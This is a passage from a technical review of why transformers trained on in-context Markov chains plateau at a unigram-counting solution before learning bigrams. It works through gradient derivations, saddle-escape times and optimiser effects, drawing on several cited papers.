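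In the bigram solution, v puts all its weight on distance one and W is the identity matrix, so a position scores 1 if the token before it matches the current token and 0 otherwise. In the unigram solution, all entries of W are equal. Edelman and colleagues also set v to zero, but v makes no difference. The shares in a mixture add up to 1, so a constant W gives every position the same score.

Neither layer can count bigrams without the other. If v is right but W is constant, the model counts unigrams, and if W is the identity but v is flat, it does something close to that. In the second case, the current token in the fifteen-token example from the first section is 2, so each position's score is the share of 2s in the sequence up to that point. Position 6 scores 1/6 and position 8 scores 2/8. The totals for tokens 0, 1 and 2 are in the proportions 0.17, 0.51 and 0.32, which is much closer to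 the unigram frequencies (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) than to the bigram frequencies (0.5, 0.5, 0). A network that had learned its second layer but not its first would therefore have a loss near the unigram plateau.

### The first step moves only the second layer

Training starts with W and v at zero, so the model first assigns probability 1/k to every token. Edelman and colleagues considered the loss at the last position, averaged over all possible sequences. For a single chain with transition matrix P and stationary distribution π, the gradient for W_ab has three factors.

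1. If the current token is a, the loss changes with the total for token s at the rate 1/k − P_as, which is the predicted probability minus the true one.
2. The total for s changes with W_ab through every position that holds s, in proportion to the share of b in that position's mixture. In a sequence of T + 1 tokens, about (T + 1)π_s positions hold s, and with v flat the share of b is about π_b.
3. The current token is a with probability π_a.

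Multiplying these factors and summing over s gives

∂L/∂W_ab ≈ π_a π_b (T + 1)(1/k − Σ_s P_as π_s).

This matches the result in the paper's appendix, where the error of the approximation grows only as log T.

Gradient descent moves each weight against its gradient, so W_ab grows when Σ_s P_as π_s is greater than 1/k. That sum is the probability that the token after a matches a token picked at random from the sequence. If the probability is above 1/k, counting tokens is a better way than guessing uniformly to predict what follows a.

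The pushes on all entries of W add up to (T + 1)(Σ_s π_s² − 1/k). The second factor is zero when π is uniform and grows as π becomes more uneven. For nearly uniform π, it is about 2/k times the unigram signal per token, so the unigram signal largely determines how strongly the first step pushes on W.

For the A and B chain from the first section, π is (5/6, 1/6). After an A, the next token matches a random token drawn from π with probability 0.9 × 5/6 + 0.1 × 1/6, or about 0.77. After a B, the probability is exactly 0.5, so the row of W for B gets no push. Per token of sequence length, W_AA gets a push of 0.185 and W_AB gets 0.037. A chain with the names A and B swapped is equally likely, and averaging over the two gives a push of 0.093 for each diagonal entry and 0.019 for each off-diagonal entry.

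The list v gets no gradient in this step. Because W is zero, the scores at every position are zero whatever its mixture contains, so changing the mixture cannot change the prediction.

### Why the second layer leans towards the identity

Averaged over many chains, the push makes W the sum of an identity part and a uniform part. Two-token unigram-optimal chains show this in its simplest form. Both rows of such a chain are (x, 1 − x), with x uniform between 0 and 1, so Σ_s P_as π_s is x² + (1 − x)². Subtracting 1/2 leaves 2(x − 1/2)². The average pushes per token are then

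- on the diagonal, the average of x² × 2(x − 1/2)², which is 1/15;
- off the diagonal, the average of x(1 − x) × 2(x − 1/2)², which is 1/60.

The diagonal entries therefore grow four times as fast. This happens because a common token is likely to be the current token and also to have a large share of every mixture. It cannot come from any relation between neighbouring tokens, because successive tokens in these chains are independent.

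The appendix of Edelman and colleagues' paper gives the same diagonal value but an off-diagonal value of 1/24, which makes the ratio 8/5. Their off-diagonal value differs because they average over all pairs of tokens, including pairs of identical ones. They claim only that the ratio is at least 8/5, which is still true. The exact ratio is 3 for three tokens and falls towards 2 as the alphabet grows.

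For the original distribution with two tokens, the paper's values are about 0.045 on the diagonal and 0.011 off it, again a ratio of about 4. On doubly stochastic chains, every π_s is 1/k and every row of P sums to 1, so Σ_s P_as π_s is 1/k and the leading term vanishes for every entry of W.

### The second step and the look-back weights

After the first step, v can start to learn. The uniform part of W still has no effect on it, because a uniform W gives every mixture the same score. The gradient for v is therefore proportional to the identity part of W, which we can call A. For the weight at distance n, it is approximately

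∂L/∂v_n ≈ A × log T × Σ_u Σ_s π_u² P_us (π_s − (P^n)_us),

where (P^n)_us is the probability that a chain at u is at s n steps later. The table gives the average push on v (the double sum with its sign reversed) for two-token chains. A positive number means that the weight at that distance grows.

| Training chains | Distance 0 (the current token) | Distance 1 | Distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original distribution | 0.011 | 0.034 | −0.002 |
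| Doubly stochastic | 0 | 0.083 | 0 |
| Unigram-optimal | 0.033 | 0 | 0 |

On the original distribution, the gradient is largest for the previous token, as the bigram solution requires. With doubly stochastic chains, the gradient at these distances points only in the right direction and is more than twice as large for the same A.

Unigram-optimal chains push v towards the current token. Edelman and colleagues give this push as zero at every distance, but their argument works only for distances of one or more. With two tokens, the previous token therefore gets the largest push only if doubly stochastic chains make up more than about two sevenths of a mixture. Their proposition covers any mixture, which is slightly too broad. Their mixture experiment used 75% doubly stochastic chains, well above this threshold, but it had at least three tokens.

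With a large enough second step, the model's output becomes a weighted sum of bigram and unigram counts, so the model is still not a pure bigram predictor. Edelman and colleagues state that, on mixtures of the two families, the bigram part has the larger weight when k is above 6. With the corrected off-diagonal value, it has the larger weight for every k.

### The even/odd pattern

The same formula explains an oddity in the trained networks. In a two-token doubly stochastic chain that repeats its current token with probability r, the push at distance n is λ^(n+1)/4, where λ = 2r − 1. λ is positive for chains that tend to repeat and negative for chains that tend to alternate. When n is even, λ^(n+1) has opposite signs for the two kinds of chain, so the pushes cancel on average. When n is odd, they add up, and the average push is 1/12 at distance 1, 1/20 at distance 3 and 1/28 at distance 5.

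So the first layer develops a bias towards looking back an odd number of tokens, even though only a distance of one is useful. Edelman and colleagues found this pattern in real transformers as well as in the minimal model. In their two-token transformer, it was visible after about 64,000 sequences, shortly before the second drop in the loss. This is good evidence that the first layer of a real transformer learns from a similar gradient, since looking back three tokens doesn't help with the task.

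### Why this produces a wait

The gradient for W is proportional to T, but the gradient for v is proportional to log T and to A, which starts at zero. Suppose T is 100 and A has reached 0.01 on the original distribution. The first-step gradient for the identity part of W has a size of about 0.034 × 101, or 3.4. The gradient for v at distance one has a size of about 0.01 × 0.034 × 3.9, or 0.0013, which is more than two thousand times smaller. Edelman and colleagues therefore needed a much larger step size to learn v in one step than to learn W, though the exact orders differ between parts of their paper. With one fixed learning rate for both layers, W moves much faster than v.

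Each layer then speeds up the other's learning. Once v favors the previous token, positions with a matching predecessor predict the next token better than other positions, which strengthens the gradient on the identity part of W. A larger identity part strengthens the gradient on v. This growth is slow at first and then sudden. During the slow phase, the model predicts much like a unigram counter because its mixtures are still nearly uniform.

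This explains why there is a wait and why it happens near the unigram loss, but not why more unigram signal would make the wait longer.

### The theorem seems to contradict the experiments

Edelman and colleagues note that in mixtures of doubly stochastic and unigram-optimal chains, effectively all of the first step's gradient comes from the unigram-optimal chains and effectively all of the second step's from the doubly stochastic ones. The unigram signal therefore biases W towards the identity, which must happen before v can learn. In their mixture experiment, however, adding unigram-optimal sequences delayed the bigram solution, even though this analysis suggests that the unigram solution is a step towards it.

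Part of the conflict comes from the assumption that sequences are very long. For doubly stochastic chains, the leading term is zero but the smaller terms are not. With two tokens and T = 100, the full sums give a push on W of about 0.77 on the diagonal and −0.28 off it, so the identity part grows by about 1.05. The leading term gives about 3.4 on the original distribution. Doubly stochastic chains therefore start W in the right direction, at roughly a third of the speed. Each unit of A also adds more to the push on v on these chains, as the table shows. Multiplying the two effects gives an early push on v of about 0.09 on doubly stochastic chains and 0.12 on the original distribution. These rough figures suggest that losing the unigram signal slows early learning much less than the theorem implies.

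Unigram-optimal chains also help only until the network has learned to count unigrams. The first-step formula contains 1/k because the network starts with a uniform guess. When the network predicts the unigram frequencies instead, π_s replaces 1/k, and the bracketed expression becomes Σ_s π_s² − Σ_s P_as π_s. On a unigram-optimal chain the two sums are equal, so the push on W is zero. Once the network counts unigrams, training on these chains even works slightly against the bigram solution, because that solution is a little less accurate on them than unigram counting.

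On ordinary chains, uneven token frequencies also weaken the gradient for v. When the network already predicts the unigram frequencies of a two-token chain, the push towards the previous token is 4π_A²π_B²λ² for each unit of A. λ is now the probability of an A after an A minus the probability of an A after a B, so it measures how much the current token influences the next one. For the A and B chain, λ is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and the push is 0.012. A doubly stochastic chain with the same λ repeats its token with probability 0.7, and its push is 0.04, more than three times as large.

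This last calculation fits the slow learning on the original distribution. It doesn't explain the mixture experiment, because there the doubly stochastic sequences still contributed their full gradient to v and the extra sequences mostly contributed nothing. The slight opposing gradient from the extra sequences seems too small to explain a clear delay.

### The first version's account

The first version of the paper uses a different minimal model and gives an explanation in which the unigram signal does cause delay. That model applies no softmax to v, and both W and v start at a small positive constant c instead of zero. Since the mixture shares no longer have to add up to 1, changing v can change the prediction even while W is uniform.

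The unigram solution in this model has a uniform W and a v that puts all its weight on the current token. Edelman and colleagues calculated the first gradient step for two tokens. As in the later version, the diagonal of W grows about four times as fast as the off-diagonal entries. But v also moves, and its push is proportional to

(t − j + 1)(t − j + 2)/2 × D,

where t is the sequence length and j = 1 stands for the current token. D is the average of Σ_s π_s² − 1/2, or about 0.11 on the original distribution. This is the same measure of unevenness that sets the total push on W in the later model.

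The gradient pushes v most strongly towards the current token, but the bigram solution needs v to favour a different position. If the gradient for W is small, W stays close to uniform, and a uniform W with a v that favours the current token is the unigram solution. Edelman and colleagues called this "passing by unigrams". They argued that a second layer that has not yet aligned both slows the first layer and biases it towards the simpler solution, and they believed something similar happens in the transformer.

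They then repeated the calculation for doubly stochastic chains, which have no unigram signal. Because D is zero, the pull of v towards the current token disappears, leaving a much smaller push in the opposite direction. At leading order, W grows only on its diagonal, and all of that growth is useful. (The formula for the growth is infinite, because the average includes chains that almost never change token, for which the approximation breaks down.) This agrees with the experiments, where transformers trained on such chains had no long plateau.

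The pull towards the current token is only slightly stronger than the pull towards the previous one. With t = 100, the factors are 5,050 and 4,950, a difference of 2%, and the factor for a token fifty positions back is still about a quarter as large. So v gets a gentle slope towards recent tokens rather than a sharp preference for the current one. The slope arises because more positions have a token a short distance back than a long distance back, and it depends on v not being normalised. In the NeurIPS model, a uniform W gives v no gradient, and a pull towards the current token appears only once W leans towards the identity. On the original distribution, that pull is about a third as strong as the one towards the previous token.

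The model that Edelman and colleagues trained for the first version also had little or no plateau at the unigram loss, even though its gradients were meant to explain such a plateau.

### How far the two accounts go

The NeurIPS analysis explains the plateau itself better, because its model normalises attention, as real transformers do, and went through both stages of learning. The first version better matches the finding that unigram signal causes delay, but its mechanism depends on a feature that transformers don't have. Neither analysis shows that the unigram solution lengthens the plateau in a real transformer.

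Both analyses also cover only two updates, whereas the base run took about 2,000. The proof for the NeurIPS model needs a first step so small that the predictions stay close to uniform. The plateau begins after the predictions have moved away from uniform, so the theorem doesn't describe the gradients during most of the wait. The first version's proof also uses a margin loss, which penalises the model when the correct token's total does not exceed the others by a set amount, whereas the experiments used cross-entropy, the average log loss. With a large enough margin, the error signal from a margin loss doesn't shrink as predictions improve, so the analysis leaves out one effect of having already learned unigram counting.

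Neither minimal model has a softmax in its second layer. In a transformer, the softmax makes the attention weights sum to one, so raising the weight of matching positions lowers the weight of the rest. In the minimal models, the scores are just added, so the uniform part of W keeps contributing unigram counts unless something else reduces it.

The optimisers also differ. Edelman and colleagues trained the minimal model with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which barely moves a weight whose gradient is tiny. They trained the transformers with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight, so a small but consistent gradient can move a weight about as fast as a large one. The gap of more than two thousand between the gradients for W and v would therefore matter less in a transformer, unless the gradient for v was very small compared with the random variation between batches. Transformers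 still plateau, so gradient size may not be the full explanation.

The theory suggests an order for the training data. In the first version of their paper, Edelman and colleagues proved that their minimal model reaches the bigram solution in two steps if the first step uses the original distribution and the second uses doubly stochastic chains with nearly uniform rows. The unigram signal would then be present only while it helps W. They did not report trying this on transformers, and the NeurIPS version leaves better orderings of the data to future work.

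### Which layer learns first?

In the minimal model, layer two has to learn before layer one because the gradient for v passes through W. The argument also applies to layers that the minimal model leaves out, such as a transformer's output layer, which turns the result of attention into a prediction. If the prediction doesn't depend on that result, better attention cannot lower the loss.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves a full order of learning for a related task. Each sequence consists of N pairs of an item and a label, followed by one of the items again, and the model must output that item's label. The paper shows that if a simplified two-layer transformer starts at zero, 19 numbers describe all its weights throughout training. In the experiments, only three mattered in the end. They determine how strongly layer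 one attends from a label to its item, how strongly layer two matches that item to the query, and how strongly the output layer uses the result.

When only those three numbers can change, the output layer always learns first, then layer two, then layer one. The output layer's learning time is proportional to the context length N, while the other two layers' times are proportional to N². For long contexts, doubling the length therefore roughly quadruples the time an induction head takes to form.

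The layers learn in this order for reasons similar to those in the Markov chain task. Untrained attention averages everything in the context, including the correct label, so the output layer can already use this average to reduce the loss. Layer two can then improve on the average, but it gets only a faint signal from layer one, whose flat attention mixes the right item with many others. Once layer two has learned to match, layer one gets a strong gradient and learns quickly.

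Predicting the average of the context corresponds to unigram counting, and here it is clearly a step towards the induction head, which needs the same output weights. When Muşat and colleagues froze the other 16 numbers at zero, the induction head formed just as fast or slightly faster. We can't conclude from this whether the averaging solution causes delay, because the three remaining numbers can still produce that solution. Their proof assumes that the query always refers to the last pair and that all items and labels are orthogonal, so it does not apply directly to Markov chains, where tokens recur and frequencies vary.

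Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, studied how the order of training the layers affects a transformer with one attention layer that must detect whether a particular symbol occurs in a string. They proved that updating the attention weights once and then fully training the output layer fails for some symbols. Updating the output layer once, then the attention weights once, and then training the output layer further succeeds for every symbol.

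They also ran these schedules on an in-context bigram task with 50 tokens, 12,500 training sequences and 50 random seeds. They fixed the first attention layer so that each position held the previous token, and trained only the second attention layer and the output layer.

| Training schedule | Training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers together | about 0.001 or less | 1.00 |
| Attention only | 3.90 | 0.02 |
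| Output layer only | 2.70 | 0.16 |
| One attention step, then output layer | 2.58 | 0.26 |
| One output step, then one attention step | 3.20 | 1.00 |
| One output step, one attention step, then output layer | about 0.001 or less | 1.00 |

Training only the attention layer left the network at chance, which for 50 tokens is a loss of 3.91 and an accuracy of 0.02. Training the output layer for one step first let the attention step find the right tokens, but the loss stayed high until further training of the output layer made the predictions confident. When both layers were trained together, the attention weights barely moved until the output layer had learned to separate the tokens.

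So a transformer has an extra dependency above the two in the minimal model, which in effect starts with an output layer that is already learned. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that this lag may help explain the sudden drops in loss that others have seen in transformers. But their bigram experiment used a first attention layer that was already correct, so it cannot show whether layer two learns before layer one. They also did not vary the unigram signal, so the experiment leaves open whether that signal delays either layer's learning further.

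## Why does training linger near a solution that is only partly right?

The two-step gradient analysis covers only the start of training, before the plateau. To study the plateau, Varre and colleagues constructed weights that make a transformer count unigrams and found that the gradient at those weights is nearly zero. A network that reaches such weights therefore gets almost no gradient towards the bigram solution, even though that solution predicts much better.

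### When errors cancel

Varre and colleagues start from a formula for the gradient that holds for any model that outputs probabilities for the next token. For a weight θ, it is

∂L/∂θ = average of Σ_s (q_s − p_s) × ∂ ln q_s / ∂θ.

Here q_s is the probability the model gives to token s, and p_s is the true probability given the whole sequence so far. The average is over all chains and sequences. The factor q_s − p_s is the prediction error. The other factor, which statisticians call the score, measures how strongly the weight influences the prediction.

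The average can be zero even if the individual errors are large, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Varre and colleagues prove that the gradient is exactly zero if the score depends only on the chain and the last few tokens, and the model predicts the true probabilities given only those tokens. The score is then the same for all sequences from one chain that end in the same few tokens, so only the average error over each such group matters. Averaging the true probabilities over a group gives the probabilities based on the last few tokens alone, which the model predicts exactly, so the average error is zero.

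For the unigram solution, the relevant number of last tokens is zero, and the argument goes as follows.

1. In a long context, the model predicts the stationary distribution π, whatever the last token is.
2. If the last token is a, the true probabilities are row a of the transition matrix, so the error is π − P_a.
3. The chain spends a share π_a of its time at a, so the average error is π − Σ_a π_a P_a. This is zero, because one step of the chain leaves π unchanged.
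4. If the score is the same whichever token came last, it multiplies an average error of zero.

In the A and B chain from the first section, π is (5/6, 1/6). The unigram solution always gives A a probability of 0.833, but the true probability is 0.9 after an A and 0.5 after a B. The errors are therefore −0.067 after an A and +0.333 after a B, and they cancel on average because A occurs five times as often as B. A weight that raised the probability of A after every token would reduce the error after an A but increase the error after a B, with no net gain. Only a weight whose effect depends on the last token could help.

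A transformer has weights of this kind in layer two. An attention head computes a query from the current position and a key from each earlier position, and the attention score is their product. In Varre and colleagues' construction of the unigram solution, all the query and key weights in layer two are zero. Changing only the query weights or only the key weights leaves every score at zero, so neither change makes the head respond to the current token, and the gradient vanishes. This holds for any sequence length and any collection of chains.

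The gradient depends on both the network's predictions and how the network represents them. Suppose we replaced the query and key weights with a single matrix, in which one weight controlled how much an A attends to earlier As. If this network counted unigrams, that weight's gradient would be π_A(π_A − P_AA), which averages about 0.011 for two-token chains from the flat prior. This is small but not zero, so the network would start to change immediately.

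### The theorem for n-grams

Varre and colleagues extend the argument to chains in which the next token depends on the last n − 1 tokens. They use a simplified two-layer transformer without MLPs. Attention in the first layer depends only on position, and the network concatenates the outputs of its heads instead of adding them. The second layer has one head, which outputs an average of the tokens it attends to.

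Each of the n − 1 heads in layer one can copy the token a particular distance back. Layer two finds the earlier positions where all the copied tokens match the current ones. To build a k-gram counter with k smaller than n, Varre and colleagues switch off the heads that would copy tokens more than k − 1 steps back and remove the corresponding parts of layer two. A constant c scales the attention scores, and as c grows, the attention settles entirely on the matching positions.

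Their theorem limits the size of the gradient at these weights. Up to constant factors, it is at most

√c × E‖p̂ − p‖² + T √c e^(−c),

where T is the sequence length, p̂ contains the frequencies that the network counts, and p contains the true probabilities given the last k − 1 tokens. The left-hand term comes from estimating probabilities from a finite context, and the right-hand term from attention that leaks to positions that do not match. Both go to zero as T and c grow together, so every lower-order counter is a near-stationary point.

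Varre and colleagues state that the left-hand term shrinks exponentially with T. That rate seems too fast, because the squared error of a frequency estimated from T observations normally shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Their conclusion still holds, because the bound goes to zero if c grows in proportion to T, as they assume.

The theorem requires very long sequences and very large weights (except in the unigram case, where the relevant weights are zero). It concerns the average loss over all possible sequences, without batch noise or weight decay. Varre and colleagues prove the bound for the simplified transformer and outline how to extend the construction to a standard one. The gradient alone also does not determine whether the loss falls in some direction away from the point or rises in every direction. Varre and colleagues suggest that the curvature of the loss or random noise eventually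 carries the network away, and leave how this happens to future work.

### Where training actually stalls

In the trigram experiment, both heads in layer one copied the previous token during the bigram plateau, whereas the theorem's construction switches off the spare head. Varre and colleagues note that the result also holds if several heads copy the same token, as long as none copies a token from further back. The experiment therefore stalled at a variant of the solution they analysed.

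This experiment ran for 16,384 updates of 128 sequences each with Adam, which is similar to the AdamW optimiser that Edelman and colleagues used. The plateaus were still clear even though the sequences had only 32 tokens and the theorem concerns infinitely long ones.

But the network does not visit every near-stationary point. Under some extra assumptions, a counter that matches only the token two steps back is also near-stationary, yet training never stalled there. The theorem therefore identifies points where training would slow down, but we need other arguments to predict which of them the network will reach.

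### The stall without a unigram signal

The argument for the unigram solution does not depend on some tokens being more common than others, so it also holds on doubly stochastic chains, where the unigram solution is a uniform guess. A network trained on these chains should also stall, which is consistent with the delay before its single drop in loss.

The theorem explains the stall, but not why Edelman and colleagues' networks learned bigrams sooner on doubly stochastic chains. To explain that, we need to know how long a network takes to leave a near-stationary point and how that time depends on the data.

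### How long it takes to leave a saddle

A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. A simple example has two weights, a and b, whose product should equal a target s. The loss is (s − ab)²/2. At a = b = 0 the gradient is zero, because changing one weight while the other is zero leaves the product at zero. The query and key weights get no gradient for the same reason.

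If both weights start at a small value ε and follow the gradient continuously, their shared value a grows at the rate a(s − a²). While a is small, this rate is approximately s × a, so the weights grow exponentially and take about (1/s) × ln(√s/ε) to reach a useful size. Dividing ε by ten adds a fixed amount to this time, while halving s approximately doubles it. With three weights and a target for their product, each weight initially grows at a rate of about s × a², and the time becomes about 1/(sε).

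The table gives the time until the product reaches half its target.

| Starting size ε | Two weights, s = 1 | Two weights, s = 0.5 | Three weights, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 8.5 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 13.1 | 999 |

The loss stays nearly flat and then drops suddenly. With two weights, s = 1 and ε = 0.01, the loss starts at 0.50 and is still 0.49 at time 2.3. By time 4.6 it is 0.125, and by 6.9 it is below 0.0001. The weights grow by the same factor in the first 2.3 units of time as in the next 2.3, apart from some slowing near the end, but the early growth barely changes the loss.

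In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) proved a similar law for fully connected networks with smooth activation functions and a squared loss. If r layers start at a small size ε, the escape time is proportional to ln(1/ε) when r = 2 and to 1/ε^(r−2) when r is 3 or more. Layers that start at an ordinary size affect only the constant factors. The escape time is also inversely proportional to the strength of the correlation between the inputs and the target, which they call the signal.

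After leaving one saddle, a network often passes close to another, where it has learned one more part of the task. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) use it to explain why many kinds of network, including those with attention, learn simple solutions first. They call a solution simple if a network can express it with few units, such as neurons or attention heads. This definition fits the Markov chain task only loosely, because Edelman and colleagues' transformer had one head per layer, so its unigram and bigram solutions used the same two heads with different weights.

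### Does the escape time explain the delay?

Escape time is inversely proportional to the signal, which suggests how the unigram solution could delay learning. Once the network predicts the unigram frequencies, only the remaining errors can drive it towards the bigram solution. The previous section's calculation shows that the gradient on layer one is then less than a third as strong on the A and B chain as on a comparable doubly stochastic chain. If escape time depended only on this gradient, it would be more than three times as long.

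This does not explain the mixture experiment. The unigram-optimal sequences cut the average bigram signal per update by a quarter, so the escape should take a third more updates. Edelman and colleagues plotted their results in a way that already allowed for that many extra updates, and the mixture group still learned more slowly.

The unigram signal could even help the network learn bigrams. On ordinary chains, learning to count unigrams enlarges the network's output weights early, so fewer small layers remain when it starts to learn bigrams. Without the unigram signal, the output weights have to grow at the same time as the attention weights, and Rawal and DeWeese's law would predict a longer wait. But transformers usually start with weights of ordinary size, so the law may not describe them well.

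### Saddles in attention networks

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Focus and Dilution*, calculated an escape rate for attention in a one-layer transformer trained on a single fixed Markov chain. Because the chain is fixed, the model can store the token frequencies in its weights instead of counting them in context. In their chains, the next token repeats the current one with probability λ and is otherwise drawn from the distribution π. The A and B chain has this form, with λ = 0.4.

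One analysis found that the weights outside attention grow first, over a time proportional to ln(1/ε), until the network predicts π after every token. This solution is a saddle point. The attention weights have barely moved by then because their gradient vanishes at zero. Near the saddle, the query and key weights grow exponentially at a rate proportional to λ.

The escape rate also depends on π. Chen and colleagues' formula gives a rate of 0.024λ when π is (5/6, 1/6) and 0.00027λ, almost ninety times lower, when π is (0.6, 0.4). If π is exactly uniform, the initial push away from zero vanishes too. Uneven token frequencies therefore help the network leave the unigram solution in this model, whereas Edelman and colleagues' experiments suggest that they hold it back.

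The two results are compatible because the networks leave the saddle in different directions. Chen and colleagues' network has no previous layer that could copy the preceding token, and its attention initially turns towards the most common token, whatever the current token is. Uneven token frequencies help it do this, though the embeddings later adjust and weaken the preference. A two-layer network that is forming a statistical induction head needs to attend to matching positions instead. So we cannot infer the effect of the unigram signal from the saddle alone, and we also need to know which weights have to grow.

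Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, tracked individual heads between plateaus. They also used a fixed chain, but the next token depended on twelve earlier tokens in three groups of unequal importance. A one-layer transformer with three heads learned one group at a time. After 60 training steps, all three heads attended to the most important group. By step 300 one head had moved to the next group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group. Varre and colleagues' trigram network behaved in much the same way.

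Yüksel and colleagues then varied how the network started and how strongly the groups differed. In a simplified version of the model, smaller starting attention weights slowed learning, as the two-weight example suggests. When all the attention weights started at exactly zero, the heads were identical and received identical updates, so the network learned only the most important group and never left that plateau. Chen and colleagues found that training in their model similarly gets stuck if all the rarer tokens are equally common, and that a small difference between their frequencies lets it continue.

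When the three groups were equally important, Yüksel and colleagues saw two stages instead of three, because the network learned the last two groups together. A larger difference in importance separated the stages more clearly. So how distinct the plateaus are depends on the strength of the signals in the data as well as the architecture. Their experiments do not show whether a strong simple signal delays the weaker ones, because they varied how far apart the strengths were.

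### Optimisers that change the wait

All these escape times are for plain gradient descent with very small steps. A different optimiser can take a different path through the same loss landscape.

*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares gradient descent with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which calculates each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. The paper studies linear attention, which omits the softmax, on in-context linear regression. Each sequence contains inputs and outputs of a new linear function, and the model must predict the output for a final input.

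Under gradient descent, the weight of a growing head increases at a rate proportional to its own square, as in the three-weight example, because the head's query, key and value weights all have to grow together. SAM keeps the same saddles under a mild condition but subtracts a term from the growth rate. This slows the learning of every part of the task and makes the learning times of the different parts more equal. An optimiser can therefore change how long training spends near each saddle without moving the saddles.

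*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses Muon, an optimiser that avoids the saddles altogether and has recently become popular for training language models, including DeepSeek-V4. Muon adjusts each layer's matrix of updates so that all its independent directions (its singular vectors) get steps of equal size. A direction with a tiny gradient then moves as fast as one with a large gradient. Spectral gradient flow is an idealised form of Muon, without momentum and with infinitely small steps.

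In the two-weight example, spectral gradient flow makes each weight grow at a constant speed of 1, however small its gradient is. With s = 1, the product reaches half its target after about 0.7 units of time, whether the weights start at 0.01 or 0.001. The long wait disappears because growth no longer depends on the current size of the weights.

Dragutinović and colleagues proved the corresponding result for linear attention on in-context linear regression. Gradient descent learns one head at a time and passes close to a saddle before each one. Spectral gradient flow does not pass through these saddles, and all the heads grow together at the same rate. The proof assumes that there are as many heads as input dimensions and that the starting weights line up with the main directions in the data.

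Their experiments with the full Muon optimiser and a softmax transformer used a different task. Each sequence counted around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of a fixed size, for example 1, 4, 7, 2 for a step of 3, and the network had to infer the step from the context. After training on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, a network trained with stochastic gradient descent handled a step of −2 almost as well as a step of 2, but a network trained with Muon did poorly on −2. Dragutinović and colleagues argue that learning one head at a time helps a network find structure shared by different cases, so skipping the saddles has a drawback.

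This cycle task is closely related to in-context Markov chains, because each number has one successor and one predecessor, which makes the chain doubly stochastic. But the sequences are deterministic, and token counts help little in predicting the next number, because for most step sizes a long sequence contains all eight numbers equally often. The experiment therefore cannot show whether Muon would shorten a delay that the unigram solution causes.

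Nobody seems to have published a test of Muon or spectral gradient flow on randomly drawn in-context Markov chains. Adam would also leave the saddle quickly in the two-weight example, yet transformers trained with it still plateau, possibly because of the batch noise mentioned in the previous section. Muon might likewise escape more slowly in practice than the theory for spectral gradient flow predicts, because it would equalise the noisy directions along with the useful ones.

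## Could something other than the unigram solution cause the delay?

The main evidence that the unigram solution causes the delay comes from two experiments by Edelman and colleagues, the graded series of chains and the mixture experiment. Both change more than the unigram signal. Other researchers have also found long plateaus on tasks where there is nothing like unigram counting to learn, so part of the delay may have a different cause.

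### The chains also differ in how much the current token matters

In a typical doubly stochastic chain, the next token depends more strongly on the current one than in an ordinary chain. For two tokens, we can measure this dependence with λ from the gradient calculations, which is the probability of an A after an A minus that of an A after a B. The average of λ² is 1/6 on the original distribution and 1/3 on uniformly drawn doubly stochastic chains.

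A network that already counts unigrams can therefore gain about 0.19 per token by learning bigrams on doubly stochastic chains, but only about 0.08 on the original distribution. If the time to leave a plateau is inversely proportional to the remaining signal, as in the two-weight example, this difference alone would make learning more than twice as fast on the doubly stochastic chains.

A fairer comparison would give both groups of chains the same λ values. We could draw an ordinary chain, calculate its λ, and replace it with the doubly stochastic chain that repeats its current token with probability (1 + λ)/2. The average gain from bigrams on these matched chains is about 0.09, close to the 0.08 on the original distribution, but the unigram signal is zero. If networks still learned much faster on the matched chains, the strength of the dependence could not be the reason.

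Edelman and colleagues don't report an experiment of this kind. Their graded series doesn't replace one, because the bigram signal varies there too, so the argument depends mostly on the mixture experiment.

### What the mixture experiment controls for

The mixture experiment avoids this problem because both groups of networks trained on the same kind of doubly stochastic chain, and the horizontal axis of its plot counts only the sequences from those chains.

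The axis does not control for noise. Suppose the gradient towards the bigram solution is weak compared with the random variation between sequences, so the signal only becomes clear over many sequences. After N doubly stochastic sequences, the total signal is N times the average per sequence, while the noise has grown only in proportion to √N. The mixture group has also trained on N/3 unigram-optimal sequences, which add no bigram signal but may each add about as much noise as a doubly stochastic sequence. The total noise would then be √(4/3) times as large, or about 15% larger.

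The mixture group would need a third more doubly stochastic sequences to reach the same signal-to-noise ratio. If the other group needed 60,000, the mixture group would need 80,000, even if unigram counting did not slow it at all. Edelman and colleagues give no figure for the delay, so we can't tell whether it is larger than this.

Under these assumptions, this estimate is an upper limit on the effect of dilution. If noise matters little, the extra sequences only weaken each update, and the extra updates make up for that.

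The optimiser could also contribute to the delay. AdamW divides each weight's step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, which covers about a thousand updates with the usual settings. Unigram-optimal sequences may produce large gradients while the network learns to count unigrams, and these could keep later steps small. The unigram signal would still cause the delay, but through AdamW's running average rather than the unigram solution itself.

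### Random tokens as a control

A third group of networks could help separate the effect of the unigram signal from that of dilution. These networks would train on 75% doubly stochastic sequences and 25% sequences of uniformly random tokens. The random sequences come from a chain whose transition probabilities are all 1/k. This chain is doubly stochastic and unigram-optimal, but it has no unigram or bigram signal.

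For three tokens, the average losses with a long context would be as follows.

| The other 25% of sequences | Uniform | Unigram | Bigram | Further gain from bigrams after unigrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram-optimal | 1.099 | 1.032 | 0.871 | 0.16 |
| Random tokens | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0.937 | 0.16 |

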